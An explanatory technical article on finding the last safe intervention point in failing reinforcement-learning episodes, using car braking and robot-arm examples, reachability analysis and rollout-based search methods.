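# Finding the last safe intervention point in reinforcement-learning episodes

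## What is the last safe intervention point?

The last safe intervention point is the latest moment in a failing run at which a second, safer controller could take over and still prevent the failure. It always comes before the failure, sometimes long before. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that carries a box on a flat plate at full speed, with only friction holding the box in place. If the arm changes direction too sharply, the box starts to slide. For a while an emergency stop can still keep it on the plate, but after that the box's inertia carries it off even if the arm stops. They label the last timestep at which an emergency stop prevents the drop t_stop, and the drop itself t_fail. An alarm that sounds between the two may correctly predict the drop, but it comes too late to prevent it.

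### Policies, episodes and takeovers

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. Time is divided into discrete steps. The state at step t, written s_t, is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. For a car, this includes its position and speed and those of the objects around it. An action is what the controller does at that step, such as braking by some amount. A policy is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to success, failure or a time limit.

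Evaluators study episodes mostly in a simulator, a program that computes the next state from the current state and the action. The main advantage here is that they can save a state mid-episode and later return to it to let the episode continue differently. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark on irreversible mistakes in robot learning, describes this ability as exclusive to simulation. A saved state must contain more than a picture of the scene. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark in which people take over from failing robot policies, stores the observations, the past actions, the simulator's internal state and the layout of the fixtures. When it restores a state, it also rebuilds the condition of the gripper's controller from the preceding actions. If any of this were missing, the restarted run would begin from a slightly different situation, and evaluators could learn little about the original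 from its outcome.

The safety-critical event is the outcome to avoid, such as a collision or a fall. A takeover at step t replaces the policy under evaluation (the tested policy, written π) with a different policy (the intervention policy, written μ), which chooses every action from s_t on. The intervention policy can be very simple. In Shangguan and colleagues' experiments, it is an emergency stop.

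### The definition

Takeover risk is the probability that the event still happens within a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon, if the intervention policy takes over at step t:

q(t) = Pr(event within H steps | μ takes over at s_t)

Now take an episode in which the event happened at step t_e, and choose a tolerance δ, the highest takeover risk that counts as safe. The last safe intervention point is

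t* = max{ t < t_e : q(t) ≤ δ }

and the lead time is t_e − t*, the number of steps between the last chance and the event. A long lead time is bad news for whoever has to catch the failure, since the takeover has to start that much earlier.

The "max" makes t* the latest step that meets the tolerance, but some earlier steps may not meet it. Risk usually grows as a crash approaches, but a robot arm halfway through a clumsy movement may be harder to rescue than the same arm a second later. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *RESCUE*, where they restarted each of 20 failed simulated robot-arm episodes 32 times from every saved checkpoint. With a scripted recovery routine taking over, the chance of success fell and then rose again in 8 of the 20 episodes, by more than sampling noise would explain.

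### A car and an obstacle

A car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s from 60 m away, and each timestep lasts 0.1 s. The tested policy never brakes, so the car covers 2 m per step. After t steps the gap is 60 − 2t metres, and the car hits the obstacle at step 30. The intervention policy brakes as hard as it can and keeps braking.

A car travelling at speed v with constant deceleration a needs v²/2a metres to stop. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure how dangerous a traffic situation is, lists this formula as the minimum stopping distance. At 20 m/s, with braking at 8 m/s², the distance is 400/16 = 25 m. If the car brakes at step 17, when the gap is 26 m, it stops 1 m before the obstacle. If it brakes at step 18, when the gap is 24 m, it hits the obstacle. Hence t* = 17, and the lead time is 13 steps, or 1.3 s.

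Suppose next that the brakes engage 0.5 s after the takeover. The car travels another 10 m at full speed in that time, so it needs 35 m to stop and the last safe step moves back to 12. One of the rear-end collision indices in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) also assumes constant speed until braking begins. If there is no delay but the brakes are weaker, at only 4 m/s², the car needs 50 m to stop. That is exactly the gap at step 5, so a takeover there would leave the car touching the obstacle. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* counts a collision as avoided only if the gap stays above zero, and by that rule the last safe step is 4.

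For comparison, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a reference driver from a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping. This driver reacts after 0.75 s and then brakes at up to 0.744 g, about 7.3 m/s². If we ignore the gradual build-up of braking force, this driver has to recognise the danger by step 8.

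| Takeover | Distance needed to stop | Last safe step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking at 8 m/s² | 25 m | 17 | 13 steps |
| Braking at 8 m/s² after a 0.5 s delay | 35 m | 12 | 18 steps |
| Braking at 4 m/s² | 50 m | 4 | 26 steps |
| Reference driver, approximately | 42 m | 8 | 22 steps |

The tested policy drives identically in every row and crashes at the same step, and only the takeover differs. This is why Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn against reading the last safe intervention point as an intrinsic property of a robot's state or its policy. The best possible intervention policy would give the latest such point, and the point of no return is the moment after which even that policy fails.

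### What the event, the horizon and the tolerance commit the evaluator to

The choice of adverse event determines which interventions count as safe. In the example with the good brakes, a takeover at step 18 still ends in a collision, but at only 4 m/s. If the evaluator cares about injuries and defines the event as an impact faster than 5 m/s, step 18 becomes safe and t* moves accordingly. In simulation, Shangguan and colleagues define a drop as beginning when the box's centre of mass sinks below that of the plate, and they count a box that twists around but stays on the plate as a success. For some tasks the event depends on a time limit. *FailPoint-X* counts a run as failed if the robot has not finished within one and a half times the average length of a human demonstration, even if the robot would eventually have succeeded. In *The Safety Shell* (2023), a design for self-driving cars that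 run several driving systems in parallel, the adverse event may also be a loss of control, a broken traffic rule or a departure from the lane, and the risk depends on both the severity of the event and its probability.

A horizon that is too short makes late takeovers look safe. After a takeover at step 18, the collision comes 20 steps later. An evaluator who watched for only 10 steps would miss it, and would see no collision for any takeover up to step 21, even though a takeover at step 21 ends with the car hitting the obstacle at more than 10 m/s. The horizon therefore has to be long enough for the intervention policy to reach a state where the danger is over, which in the example means a standstill after 25 steps. If the horizon is very long, unrelated trouble later in the episode counts against the takeover.

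When the event is a missed deadline, the last safe intervention point depends on how much time the rescuer gets. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' main experiments, every failure was a robot arm running out of time at step 220, so a rescue at step t had only the remaining 220 − t steps to finish the task. They also tried giving the rescuer a fresh allowance equal to the length of a typical successful run. For one of their two robot policies, this moved the last recoverable checkpoint later by 30 steps in the typical case and changed the labels of 29 out of 55 failures. They ran this check before correcting a fault in some of the episodes, so the exact size of the shift deserves little weight, but the time allowance clearly affects the result.

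The tolerance δ matters only when outcomes are uncertain. In the braking example as it stands, q(t) is either 0 or 1, so every tolerance below 1 gives the same answer. Suppose instead that the road is wet on one day in ten, that the brakes then manage only 4 m/s², and that nobody knows in advance which days will be wet. A takeover by step 4 always works, one from step 5 to step 17 fails one time in ten, and one from step 18 on always fails. The last safe intervention point is step 17 with δ = 0.1 and step 4 with δ = 0.05. Lowering the tolerance by 0.05 therefore moves the deadline 1.3 s earlier, which is most of the time available.

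Published tolerances can be loose. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues call a checkpoint recoverable when the estimated probability of finishing the task is at least τ, which corresponds to 1 − δ. Their main results use τ = 0.5, so up to half of the rescues at such a point may fail. That seems reasonable for a laboratory arm that has fumbled a block but would be far too loose for a car. In the simplest version of their test, the tested policy continued alone from each checkpoint, with small random disturbances to its movements. At tolerances of δ = 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, 18, 14 and 13 of the 66 failures had at least one recoverable checkpoint. The median position of the last such checkpoint was step 40, 44 and 32, respectively. In any single episode, a stricter tolerance can only move the point earlier or leave it unchanged, so the rise from 40 to 44 must come from the change in which episodes the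 median covers.

### When no takeover would have worked

At the middle tolerance, those counts leave 52 of the 66 failures without a recoverable checkpoint. In such an episode, t* and the lead time are undefined. The same is true for the car if the episode begins with the obstacle 20 m away, because the car needs 25 m to stop and braking at any step is too late to prevent the collision. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* assigns the value minus infinity in this situation. Setting t* to step 0 would be a mistake because it would imply that a takeover at the start succeeds.

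Any report of an average lead time should also give the number of undefined cases. The average excludes those cases, so it describes only the failures that the intervention policy could have prevented. If the policy is weak, these failures may be few and unusually easy to prevent.

### Other names for the same deadline

Neighbouring fields have their own terms, which correspond to t* in slightly different ways. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues use the terms "recoverability horizon" or "last recoverable state", and their definition is the one above with success in place of failure, apart from how time is measured. *The Safety Shell* uses the phrase "last safe intervention time". If none of the parallel driving systems offers a safe plan, the car may wait for one to recover, but it must start its emergency manoeuvre at or near that time.

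The driving measures in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* count time from the present moment. Time to Maneuver is the longest one can wait before starting a given manoeuvre and still avoid the collision. It is called Time to Brake when the manoeuvre is braking, and Time to React is the largest such value over a set of manoeuvres. At the start of the example, with the stronger brakes, Time to Brake is just under 1.75 s. Ten steps later it is just under 0.75 s, although the deadline itself has not changed. These measures also depend on a prediction of how everyone will move, whereas t* is defined for an episode that has already ended in the event.

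*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which deals with programs that carry out tasks on websites, defines the "first fatal step" as the first action after which the task can no longer be completed within the allowed number of steps. The last recoverable state is the one just before that action. This is a point of no return in the sense above, because the test is whether any sequence of actions could still succeed. The step limit gives even an aimless failure a definite fatal step. An agent that rereads the same pages without ever clicking anything wrong will eventually have too few steps left for the shortest solution.

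### Origins

The oldest related idea is the point of no return in air navigation. The glossary of ANAC, Brazil's civil aviation agency, takes its definition of *point of no return* from a 1980 aeronautical dictionary, which describes it as the farthest point from base that an aircraft can reach and still return with a given safety margin of fuel. Driving research started with time-to-collision, the time left until impact at the current distance and speed. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces this measure to work by Hayward in 1972. Time-to-brake is the time left until braking has to begin. Wang and colleagues report that one emergency braking system from 2011 triggered the brakes when that value reached zero.

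## How does the answer depend on the policy that takes over?

Time-to-brake covers only one way to avoid an obstacle. If the next lane is free, a car too close to stop may still have time to swerve. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to look for the last safe step for one intervention policy, for the best policy in a finite set, or for the best possible policy.

Write q_μ(t) for the takeover risk when policy μ takes over at step t. For a finite set M of policies, the risk that matters is the smallest one in the set. For the best possible policy, it is the smallest over all policies:

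q_M(t) = min { q_μ(t) : μ in M }

q_all(t) = min { q_μ(t) : μ any policy }

Each of these risks has its own last safe intervention point. If the event, the horizon and the tolerance are the same throughout, the points always come in this order, for every μ in M:

t*(μ) ≤ t*(M) ≤ t*(all)

If a step is safe for μ, it is also safe for any set that contains μ, because μ can be chosen from that set. Enlarging the set can therefore only add safe steps, so the latest safe step stays where it is or moves later. The last term, t*(all), is the point of no return. If a fallback works at step 17, the point of no return is at step 17 or later. If the same fallback fails at step 18, the point of no return could still be at step 18 or later, because a different policy might have succeeded.

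### Time to manoeuvre and time to react

Time to manoeuvre (TTM) covers the case of one manoeuvre, and time to react (TTR) that of a finite set. In slightly simplified notation, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* gives these formulas:

TTM(t, m) = max { w in [0, TTC(t)] : starting m at time t + w keeps the distance above zero from then on }

TTR(t) = max { TTM(t, m) : m in M }

TTC(t) is the time to collision if nothing changes, m is a manoeuvre and w is the wait before it starts. In the review's example, the set M consists of braking, steering and "kickdown" (full acceleration).

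In the car example, the impact comes at 3.0 s, and braking at 8 m/s² has to start by 1.75 s. Suppose the car can also swerve, accelerating sideways at 4 m/s², and is clear of the obstacle once it has moved 2 m sideways. The sideways distance after time t is at²/2, where a is the acceleration, so the swerve takes 1.0 s and must start by 2.0 s. Kickdown (accelerating hard) would only make the crash happen sooner, so its latest start time is set to minus infinity. The time to react is the latest of the three start times, 2.0 s. With steps of 0.1 s, adding the swerve moves the last safe step from 17 to 20.

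This figure holds only if the policy that takes over picks the right manoeuvre. At step 19, swerving works but braking does not. A fallback system that can do both but always brakes first must take over by step 17.

The point of no return also depends on the tyres' grip. Suppose they can provide up to 8 m/s² of acceleration in total, in any direction. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses a limit of this kind, the friction circle, under which a car that brakes hard has less grip left for steering. A swerve at the full 8 m/s² still works at step 22. At step 23 the gap is 14 m, and a car swerving this hard reaches the obstacle after 0.70 s, having moved 1.96 m sideways, which is 4 cm too little. Hard braking also fails at this step, but braking at 2.4 m/s² while steering at 7.6 m/s² works, because the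 car arrives after 0.73 s and has moved 2.04 m sideways.

At step 24 the gap is 12 m. A car that could brake at 8 m/s² and steer at 8 m/s² simultaneously, which real tyres do not allow, would reach the obstacle after 0.70 s. It would have moved only 1.94 m sideways, which is too little to clear the obstacle. A real car cannot do better, so no policy can avoid a collision from step 24, and the point of no return is step 23.

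| What can take over | Last safe step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Braking at 8 m/s² | 17 | 13 steps |
| Swerve at 4 m/s² | 20 | 10 steps |
| Better of these two | 20 | 10 steps |
| Swerve at 8 m/s² | 22 | 8 steps |
| Any policy within the tyre limit | 23 | 7 steps |

### Bounds from above

The argument for step 24 assumes a car that is better than the real one. If a search finds no escape, it may just have been too narrow. According to *Determining the Nonexistence of Evasive Trajectories for Collision Avoidance Systems*, most motion planning algorithms for cars cannot determine whether a collision-free trajectory exists.

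In *Worst-case Analysis of the Time-To-React Using Reachable Sets*, Söntges, Koschi and Althoff use a simplified car to identify situations where no policy can avoid a collision. In their examples, the car is a point that can accelerate at up to 10 m/s² along the road and up to 10 m/s² across it at the same time. At each time step, they compute the set of positions and velocities the car could reach and remove those that collide. Where the exact set takes too much computation, they use a larger one that contains it. If the set is empty at the end of a 3 s horizon, the simplified car has no evasive trajectory, so a real car has none either.

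In one test, a car drove at 20 m/s on a rural road towards an obstacle in its lane. The upper bound on the time to react was 0.8 s, and a trajectory planner found an escape that began at 0.7 s. With timesteps of 0.01 s, the two values were 0.79 s and 0.72 s. At an urban intersection, they were 1.1 s and 1.0 s. The values are close, but the planner steered the same simplified car that was used to compute the upper bound. Only the upper bound carries over to a real vehicle, whose last chance to escape on the rural road may come well before 0.72 s.

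Söntges and colleagues also use "time to react" differently from the formula above. They consider every evasive trajectory that the car's dynamics allow, which corresponds to t*(all). The review takes the maximum over a chosen set, which corresponds to t*(M). Published "time to react" values are comparable only if they use the same definition.

For the broader sense, they prove that once no escape exists along a given trajectory, none exists at any later step. Otherwise the car could have escaped from the earlier step too, by carrying on for a while and then making the later escape. This does not hold for a fixed intervention policy, which starts its own manoeuvre immediately and cannot first carry on as before. That is why the chance of rescue could fall and then rise again in some robot-arm episodes.

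### How a weak fallback distorts the picture

In robotics, a state beyond the point of no return is called an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* defines it as a state from which a collision eventually follows, whatever trajectory the robot takes. A textbook passage, *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle driving at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 m away, with about 0.07 s left before it hits.

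Parthasarathi and Fraichard (2007), in *An Inevitable Collision State-Checker for a Car-Like Vehicle*, state the ordering argument in terms of inevitable collision states. The states from which every manoeuvre in a chosen set ends in a collision include all the inevitable collision states, but usually some escapable ones as well. Parthasarathi and Fraichard warn that if the set is badly chosen, most states may wrongly count as lost.

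*Model Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers* (2021), which deals with collisions between fixed-wing drones, contains an extreme example. One of its evasive manoeuvres is to keep flying straight. If this is the only manoeuvre considered, two drones on a collision course are in the unsafe set however far apart they are, even if they have ample time to turn. An evaluator who treated this result as the point of no return would conclude that the collision was unavoidable from the start.

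Braking is a good choice among stationary obstacles, because a robot that has stopped safely stays safe. It is less reliable among moving objects, which can run into the stopped robot. Parthasarathi and Fraichard therefore add one "imitating manoeuvre" for each moving object. The robot first matches the object's speed and direction and then copies its movements, so the distance between them stays constant. Braking is the special case in which the imitated object is stationary. The manoeuvre is only available if the robot can move the way the object does, and checking it in advance requires knowing the object's future path. In their case study, every moving object keeps a constant velocity.

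### The viability kernel

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system out of failure indefinitely. With an unlimited horizon and no randomness, the point of no return is the last step at which the episode is in the kernel. That point may come later with a finite horizon, because the system only has to survive for H steps.

Reachability analysis computes the kernel backwards from the failure states. Let K_n be the set of states from which the system can survive n more steps:

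K_0 = all states outside the failure set

K_(n+1) = the states in K_0 from which some action leads into K_n

The sets shrink until they stop changing, and the final set is the kernel. For example, suppose a car on a road divided into cells moves v cells per step. It can change v by at most one before each move, and it crashes if the gap reaches zero. At v = 3, any gap of at least one cell belongs to K_0. To survive one step, the car slows to 2 and moves two cells, so it needs a gap of at least 3. To survive two steps, it moves two cells and then one, so it needs at least 4. It can stand still in the third step, so the requirement stays at 4. For a problem this small, the recursion determines exactly which states are safe.

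For continuous quantities such as distance, a related recursion computes a safety margin in place of a yes or no. Let ℓ(s) be the distance to failure in state s, which is zero or negative in a failure:

V_0(s) = ℓ(s)

V_(n+1)(s) = min { ℓ(s), max over actions of min over disturbances of V_n(next state) }

The result is how close the system comes to failure when the controller acts as well as possible and disturbances such as wind are as harmful as possible. A positive value means that the controller can avoid failure. The action that attains the maximum is the best response, so the calculation gives an intervention policy as well as the deadline. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) describes the continuous-time version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, which replaces the recursion with a differential equation.

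*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) expresses this value as the distance to the obstacle minus a correction for the robot's dynamics. In the braking example at step 17, the distance is 26 m. If the car can only brake, it needs 25 m to stop, so the correction is 25 m and the value is 1 m, the closest the car comes to the obstacle.

The last safe step also depends on which disturbances the analysis assumes. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines the "backward reachable tube" as the states from which the system enters the failure set under some worst-case disturbance, whatever the controller does. A rescue from inside the tube may still succeed in everyday conditions. In the example with the occasionally wet road, a worst-case analysis puts the last safe step for braking at 4, although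 braking at step 17 also works on a dry day.

Yan and colleagues tested a traffic safety metric that assumes one nearby car will do whatever is most dangerous. When another car changed into the lane next to the test vehicle, the metric raised an alarm because that car could have continued into the test vehicle's lane. The car never did, and the recorded trajectories showed no danger.

The main drawback of reachability analysis is the amount of computation it requires. The standard method stores the value at every point of a grid over the state space. With 100 points per variable, two variables require 10,000 values and five require 10 billion. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) puts the practical limit at about five state variables and shows how to go further when a system splits into independent parts. Newer methods train a neural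 network to approximate the value. Paudel and Borquez explain that the computation required then depends mainly on how complicated the value function is, and Derajić applied this approach to systems with 13 state variables. However, near the boundary of the kernel, where the last safe point lies, even a small approximation error can change the sign of the value.

### When outcomes are random

In a random environment, the counterpart of the kernel is the smallest event probability that any policy can achieve. A similar recursion computes it:

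p_0(s) = 1 if s is a failure state, otherwise 0

p_(n+1)(s) = 1 if s is a failure state, otherwise min over actions of E[p_n(next state)]

E is the average over the possible next states. After H rounds, p_H(s_t) equals q_all(t). The point of no return is the last step before the event at which this risk is at most δ. Unlike in the deterministic case, the risk can fall again during an episode, for example if a gust of wind dies down.

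*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Ganai, Gong and colleagues, uses the same recursion for a given policy, without the minimum over actions. It also defines an "optimal" version, which is the event probability under the policy with the lowest discounted total cost of violations. Another policy may have a lower event probability. Suppose one action always leads to a scrape with a cost of 1, and another has a 10% chance of leading to a crash with a cost of 100. The expected costs are 1 and 10, so the lowest-cost policy takes the first action. If the event is any contact, that policy has an event probability of 1, while the other action has 0.1. An evaluator who used the "optimal" version with δ = 0.1 would therefore classify a recoverable state as unrecoverable. This problem doesn't arise without randomness, because a policy then has zero cost exactly when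 it never causes a violation.

### Rescuers that could not exist outside the simulator

A rescue in simulation is evidence about the real system only if the real system could have carried it out. A simulated intervention policy may have better information or hardware than any deployable policy. When such a policy succeeds at step 20, the ordering argument no longer shows that a deployable policy could have succeeded at that step.

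One such advantage is exact knowledge of the state. A simulator can supply the true positions and speeds, while a robot has to estimate them from noisy sensors. In the braking example, a car that overestimates the gap by 2 m puts it at 26 m at step 18, when the true gap is 24 m. If the car waits for what appears to be the last safe moment, it crashes. Paudel and Borquez point out that a safety filter, which overrides the controller at the edge of the safe set, has the same problem when it acts on estimates, because the true state may already be outside that set. They include the estimate's uncertainty in the reachability calculation, so the filter steps in earlier when the estimate is poor. This nearly eliminated collisions in their simulations. However, their probability guarantee applies to each moment separately, not to a whole trajectory.

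Ideal actuators also make a takeover look better than it is, because a simulated car can start its swerve instantly. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) describes a 2011 experiment in which drivers needed 0.7 s on average to recognise an obstacle and start steering. The avoidance manoeuvre then took another 1.13 s. If the takeover in the car example were equally slow, it would have to begin 1.83 s before the impact, and the last safe step for swerving would be 11 instead of 20.

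Foreknowledge in an intervention policy is harder to notice. Suppose a pedestrian in front of the car is about to jump left or right with equal probability, and the car has to commit to a side before the jump. A policy that knows the outcome always picks the free side, so its takeover risk is 0, while a policy that has to guess has a risk of 0.5. An evaluator can accidentally introduce foreknowledge by trying many action sequences from the same saved state with the same random numbers and keeping the one that works.

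Yan and colleagues deliberately use foreknowledge to find the moment at which a collision became unavoidable. They take the paths that the other vehicles went on to follow and check whether any sequence of steering and braking would have avoided every vehicle. This removes prediction errors. In one simulated crash, a metric based on the assumption that a neighbouring car would keep its speed and heading still showed an escape at timestep 76. The car cut in more sharply than predicted, and the recorded paths showed that no escape was left.

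But a driver at an earlier step would not have known those paths, and might have needed to act sooner to guard against other moves the neighbour could have made. The method also assumes that the other vehicles would not have reacted to the evasive manoeuvre. If the neighbour would have braked on seeing the car swerve, a takeover could have worked even after the collision had become unavoidable under the method's assumptions.

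## How is the point found in a recorded episode?

In a simulator, an evaluator can find the last safe intervention point by trying the takeover at different steps of the episode. Each trial is a branching rollout, a simulation that starts from a saved state of the episode and continues under a different policy. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the tested policy π until the event happens at step t_e, and save the complete simulator state along the way.
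2. Pick a step t before the event and restore s_t.
3. Let the intervention policy μ choose every action for the next H steps, and record whether the event happens.
4. Go back to s_t and repeat, for N rollouts in total. The fraction that end in the event is an estimate of the takeover risk q(t).
5. Mark the step as safe if the rollouts support q(t) ≤ δ. Then move to another step.

In their robot-arm experiments, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran 128,340 rollouts from 10,083 saved states. The scripted recovery first freezes the arm for 8 steps, then lowers it and opens the gripper if the last gripper command calls for that. It then pulls the arm back for 8 steps and lets it settle for 4. The tested policy then resumes, so μ is the script followed by π. Of the 66 failures discussed above, 33 had at least one checkpoint that passed the test with this recovery, compared with 14 when the tested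 policy continued without it. They saved a state only every 8 or 10 steps, when the robot policy commits to its next batch of actions, so the test can miss a safe step between two checkpoints.

The results are unreliable if the restored state differs from the original. One check is to let the tested policy continue from the restored state under the original conditions, which should reproduce the rest of the episode, including the failure. In 3,000 such replays, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found no deviation in the arm's joint positions. A stricter test without added disturbances showed that, in episodes with simulated sensor noise, the policy did not receive the same observations in the restored runs as in the original. They fixed this fault and reran the affected episodes. Even a perfect replay does not prove that the restored state is complete. For example, if the simulator restores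 the wrong friction for a surface that only the rescuer touches, the replay will match but the rollouts under μ will be wrong.

The rollouts also have to be long enough. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (2024) describes a controller that simulates its backup policy in the background and replaces an action if the simulation ends in a collision. In a test with random actions, simulating only the current step or one step further delayed collisions only slightly.

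### Backward scan and binary search

The evaluator still has to decide which steps of the episode to test. In the pseudocode below, safe(t) carries out steps 2 to 4 and returns true if the takeover risk at step t is within the tolerance.

```
backward scan:
    for t = t_e - 1 down to 0:
        if safe(t): return t
    return none

binary search:
    low = 0;  high = t_e - 1;  best = none
    while low <= high:
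        mid = floor((low + high) / 2)
        if safe(mid):  best = mid;  low = mid + 1
        else:          high = mid - 1
    return best
```

The backward scan starts just before the event and stops at the first safe step it finds, which is t* by definition. Binary search tests the middle of the remaining range and discards half the range each time. In the first braking example, where the car hits the obstacle at step 30, binary search tests steps 14, 22, 18, 16 and 17 and returns 17. The backward scan needs 13 tests, from step 29 down to step 17, to find the same step. With 1,000 steps, binary search needs at most 10 tests.

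### When binary search is valid

When binary search finds an unsafe step, it discards all later steps without testing them. This is justified only if no safe step can follow an unsafe one. In a deterministic world, that holds if "safe" means that the best possible policy could still avoid the event.

The proof uses the argument that Söntges and colleagues apply to cars, that the system could continue for one more step and then make the later escape. If some sequence of actions avoids the event for H steps from s_(t+1), the system can start from s_t, repeat a_t, the action that the tested policy took at step t, and then follow that sequence. In a deterministic world, a_t leads to s_(t+1) again, so s_t is safe too. Every state after an unsafe one must therefore be unsafe. The safety flags along the episode (1 for safe, 0 for unsafe) are a run of 1s followed by a run of 0s, and binary search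 finds the last 1.

If the event is a missed deadline, the proof requires all takeovers to share a deadline, as they do for a web agent's first fatal step. The proof fails if each rescuer gets a fresh allowance of B steps, because a rescue that takes exactly B steps from s_(t+1) takes B + 1 steps from s_t by the route in the proof.

The proof also fails if transitions are random, because taking a_t again may not lead to s_(t+1). It fails for a fixed intervention policy too, because the policy may not be able to start with a_t. For example, a walking robot's intervention policy might be to freeze all its joints. The robot stays upright if it freezes with both feet on the ground but falls over if it freezes mid-stride, so freezing can become unsafe and then safe again as it walks.

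Suppose the robot falls at step 8, and the flags for steps 0 to 7 are 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. Binary search tests step 3, finds it unsafe and discards everything after it. It then tests steps 1 and 2 and returns step 2. The backward scan tests steps 7, 6, 5 and 4 and returns step 4, which is correct. If binary search rounded its midpoints up instead of down, it would happen to test step 4 first and return the correct step.

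Binary search returns a step that it has tested and found safe, so apart from sampling errors, its answer may be too early but not too late. The reported lead time may therefore be too long, which makes the failure look harder to catch than it was. An evaluator who wants to keep the speed of binary search can spot-check some steps between its answer and the event.

For some fixed policies, binary search is still exact. In the braking example, the tested policy never slows down, so once the car is too close to stop, it stays too close. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saw the chance of success fall and rise again with the scripted recovery, but not when the tested policy carried on alone. They test every checkpoint and take the latest one that passes, so their method does not depend on the order of the flags. They also describe a similar measure from CheckVLA, a method for detecting and repairing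 a robot's failures during a task. CheckVLA's "irreversibility time" is the point after which no repair in a fixed set restores success.

### How many rollouts are needed

The number of rollouts per step depends mainly on the tolerance. If the takeover risk is q, the probability of seeing no event in N independent rollouts is (1 − q)^N. With N = 300 and q = 0.01, this is about 5%. So if 300 rollouts produce no event, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the risk is at most about 1%. A tolerance of 0.1% would require about 3,000 rollouts without an event.

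For an episode of 1,000 steps, 10 tests of 300 rollouts each come to 3,000 rollouts, while testing every step takes 300,000. But the evaluator can stop testing a step as soon as one rollout ends in the event, because the step has then failed the test. Suppose that takeovers up to step 900 always work and later ones always fail:

| Search | Steps tested | Rollouts at 300 per step | Rollouts when each test stops at the first event |
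|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | 10 | 3,000 | 2,103 |
| Backward scan | 100 | 30,000 | 399 |
| Every step | 1,000 | 300,000 | 270,399 |

With early stopping, the backward scan needs the fewest rollouts of the three methods. It tests 99 steps where a takeover always fails, using one rollout each, and then one safe step, using 300. Binary search tests only 10 steps, but 7 of them are safe and need 300 rollouts each. The scan's advantage shrinks if takeovers after step 900 fail only occasionally, because it then needs many rollouts to reject each step. It also shrinks if the lead time is very long.

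Testing many steps also makes an error more likely. A step with a risk just above 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the test. If 20 such steps lie between t* and the event, the backward scan has about a 63% chance of wrongly accepting one of them and reporting a deadline that is too late. The evaluator can guard against this by retesting the chosen step with a new batch of rollouts.

The test can also reject safe steps. A step with a risk of 0.5% is well within a 1% tolerance, but it has a 78% chance of producing at least one event in 300 rollouts. Such an error excludes only that step in a backward scan, but it also excludes all later steps in a binary search.

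Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used far fewer rollouts, because they only required a success rate of 50%. They started with 4 rollouts per checkpoint and increased this to 16 where the result was close to the threshold. They used a cautious estimate of the success rate, the 25th percentile of a Bayesian posterior, so a checkpoint passes if at least 3 of 4 rollouts succeed, or 10 of 16. When they repeated the analysis of 20 failures with 32 rollouts at every checkpoint, the labels changed at 9 of 560 checkpoints when the tested policy carried on and at 6 of 560 with the scripted recovery. The last recoverable checkpoint moved in 3 episodes and 1 episode, respectively.

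So few rollouts would not be enough for a safety-critical system. If all four rollouts succeed, we can only say with 95% confidence that the risk of failure is below 53%. With sixteen successes out of sixteen, that upper bound falls to 17%.

### The same noise or fresh noise

Simulators produce randomness with a random-number generator, and the evaluator can save and restore its state along with the rest of the simulator's state. If the evaluator restores it, the wind after a takeover can blow exactly as it did in the original episode. The evaluator can instead draw new random numbers for every rollout.

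Replaying the original noise shows whether a takeover at step t would have prevented this particular crash. If μ is deterministic, one rollout per step is enough. Sampling fresh noise instead shows how likely a takeover at step t is to fail when the future noise is unknown. This probability is the takeover risk q(t), which is the relevant quantity for deciding when a system should hand over control in future.

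The two methods can give quite different deadlines. In the car example, the road is wet on one day in ten. If δ = 0.05 and the recorded crash happened on a dry day, replaying the same conditions puts the last safe step at 17, while drawing the weather again at random puts it at 4. If δ = 0.1 and the crash happened on a wet day, replaying gives step 4 and redrawing gives step 17.

In this example, whether the road is wet is part of the saved state, so an evaluator who redraws only what happens after the takeover will get the same road in every rollout. To measure the risk for a driver who does not know whether the road is wet, the evaluator also has to redraw the road's condition. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues kept the sensor noise of the original episode but drew new disturbances to the arm's movements.

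Replaying noise also requires careful programming. If all random numbers come from a single stream and μ uses one more than π did, every later number shifts by one place and the wind changes. Separate streams for the wind, the traffic and the policy, each tied to the timestep, avoid this.

In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) measured both quantities in simulated highway driving. For each crash, their method searches for changes to the last five actions that would have avoided it. The driving policy crashed in 247 of 1,000 episodes, and the method found an alternative for 89% of these crashes. The search keeps only alternatives that work when the other cars behave exactly as recorded. In tests that varied the other cars' behaviour, these alternatives avoided a crash with an average probability of 0.85, compared with averages of 0.61 to 0.76 for simpler methods that change only one action.

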